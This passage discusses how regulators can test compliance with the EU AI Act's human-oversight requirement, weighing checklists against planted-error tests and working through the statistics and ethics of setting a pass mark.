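*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with empirical tests as ways for an outside body to check whether an organisation complies with Article 14 of the AI Act.

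A checklist might cover whether the system has a stop button and whether the reviewer has learned about automation bias. Checklists are cheap and resemble the way auditors already work, but an organisation can satisfy every item without catching any errors. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers employers detailed questions about Article 14, including whether more than one person oversees each case. An employer whose two reviewers both approve everything could truthfully answer yes. The EDPS says its own checklist is not a formal compliance test.

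In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the reviewers notice problems and override the outputs they should. This provides real evidence, but it takes money and expertise that a small company may not have. The results may not apply to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or staff change.

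Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive. That could miss the most worrying organisations, those with a clear but misleading pass on the checklist. A small planted-error test takes little reviewing time, so a regulator could reasonably expect one from any large organisation whose system can cause people to lose their income.

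Someone still has to decide what test result counts as a pass. The ICO tells organisations to document target accuracy rates and tolerances in their test plans. But the number of errors that a given detection rate lets through depends on how many flags are wrong. If reviewers catch 70% of wrong flags, they miss 120 when 400 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and six when 20 are.

A limit on the wrongful outputs that get through would be more informative. To keep them below 1% of all flags, reviewers would have to catch more than half of the errors if 2% of flags are wrong, but more than 97.5% if 40% are wrong. A test with 50 planted errors could not show a 97.5% catch rate, because even if reviewers caught all 50, the lower bound of the confidence interval would be about 93%. They would have to catch all of about 150 planted errors to raise the lower bound to 97.5%. This is a practical reason to follow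 the EDPS's advice and repair a bad system before relying on people to correct it.

Choosing the pass mark is also a moral decision, because it sets how many people the agency is prepared to wrong. Baum and Laux note that there is no objective standard of "safe enough", and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how effective oversight has to be. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify in hindsight whatever it had done. Publishing the pass mark before the test would at least prevent the agency from setting it to fit the result.

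Rights also make testing harder because people may disagree about which outputs are wrongful. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that views of the correct outcome can change over time. They think that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias affected a decision. An agency can build its planted errors from cases that courts have already decided, or on which its lawyers agree, but this tests reviewers only on the clearer violations. For disputed cases, it can ask several lawyers to read the reviewer's reasons and judge whether she considered the right questions, even if they would have answered them differently.
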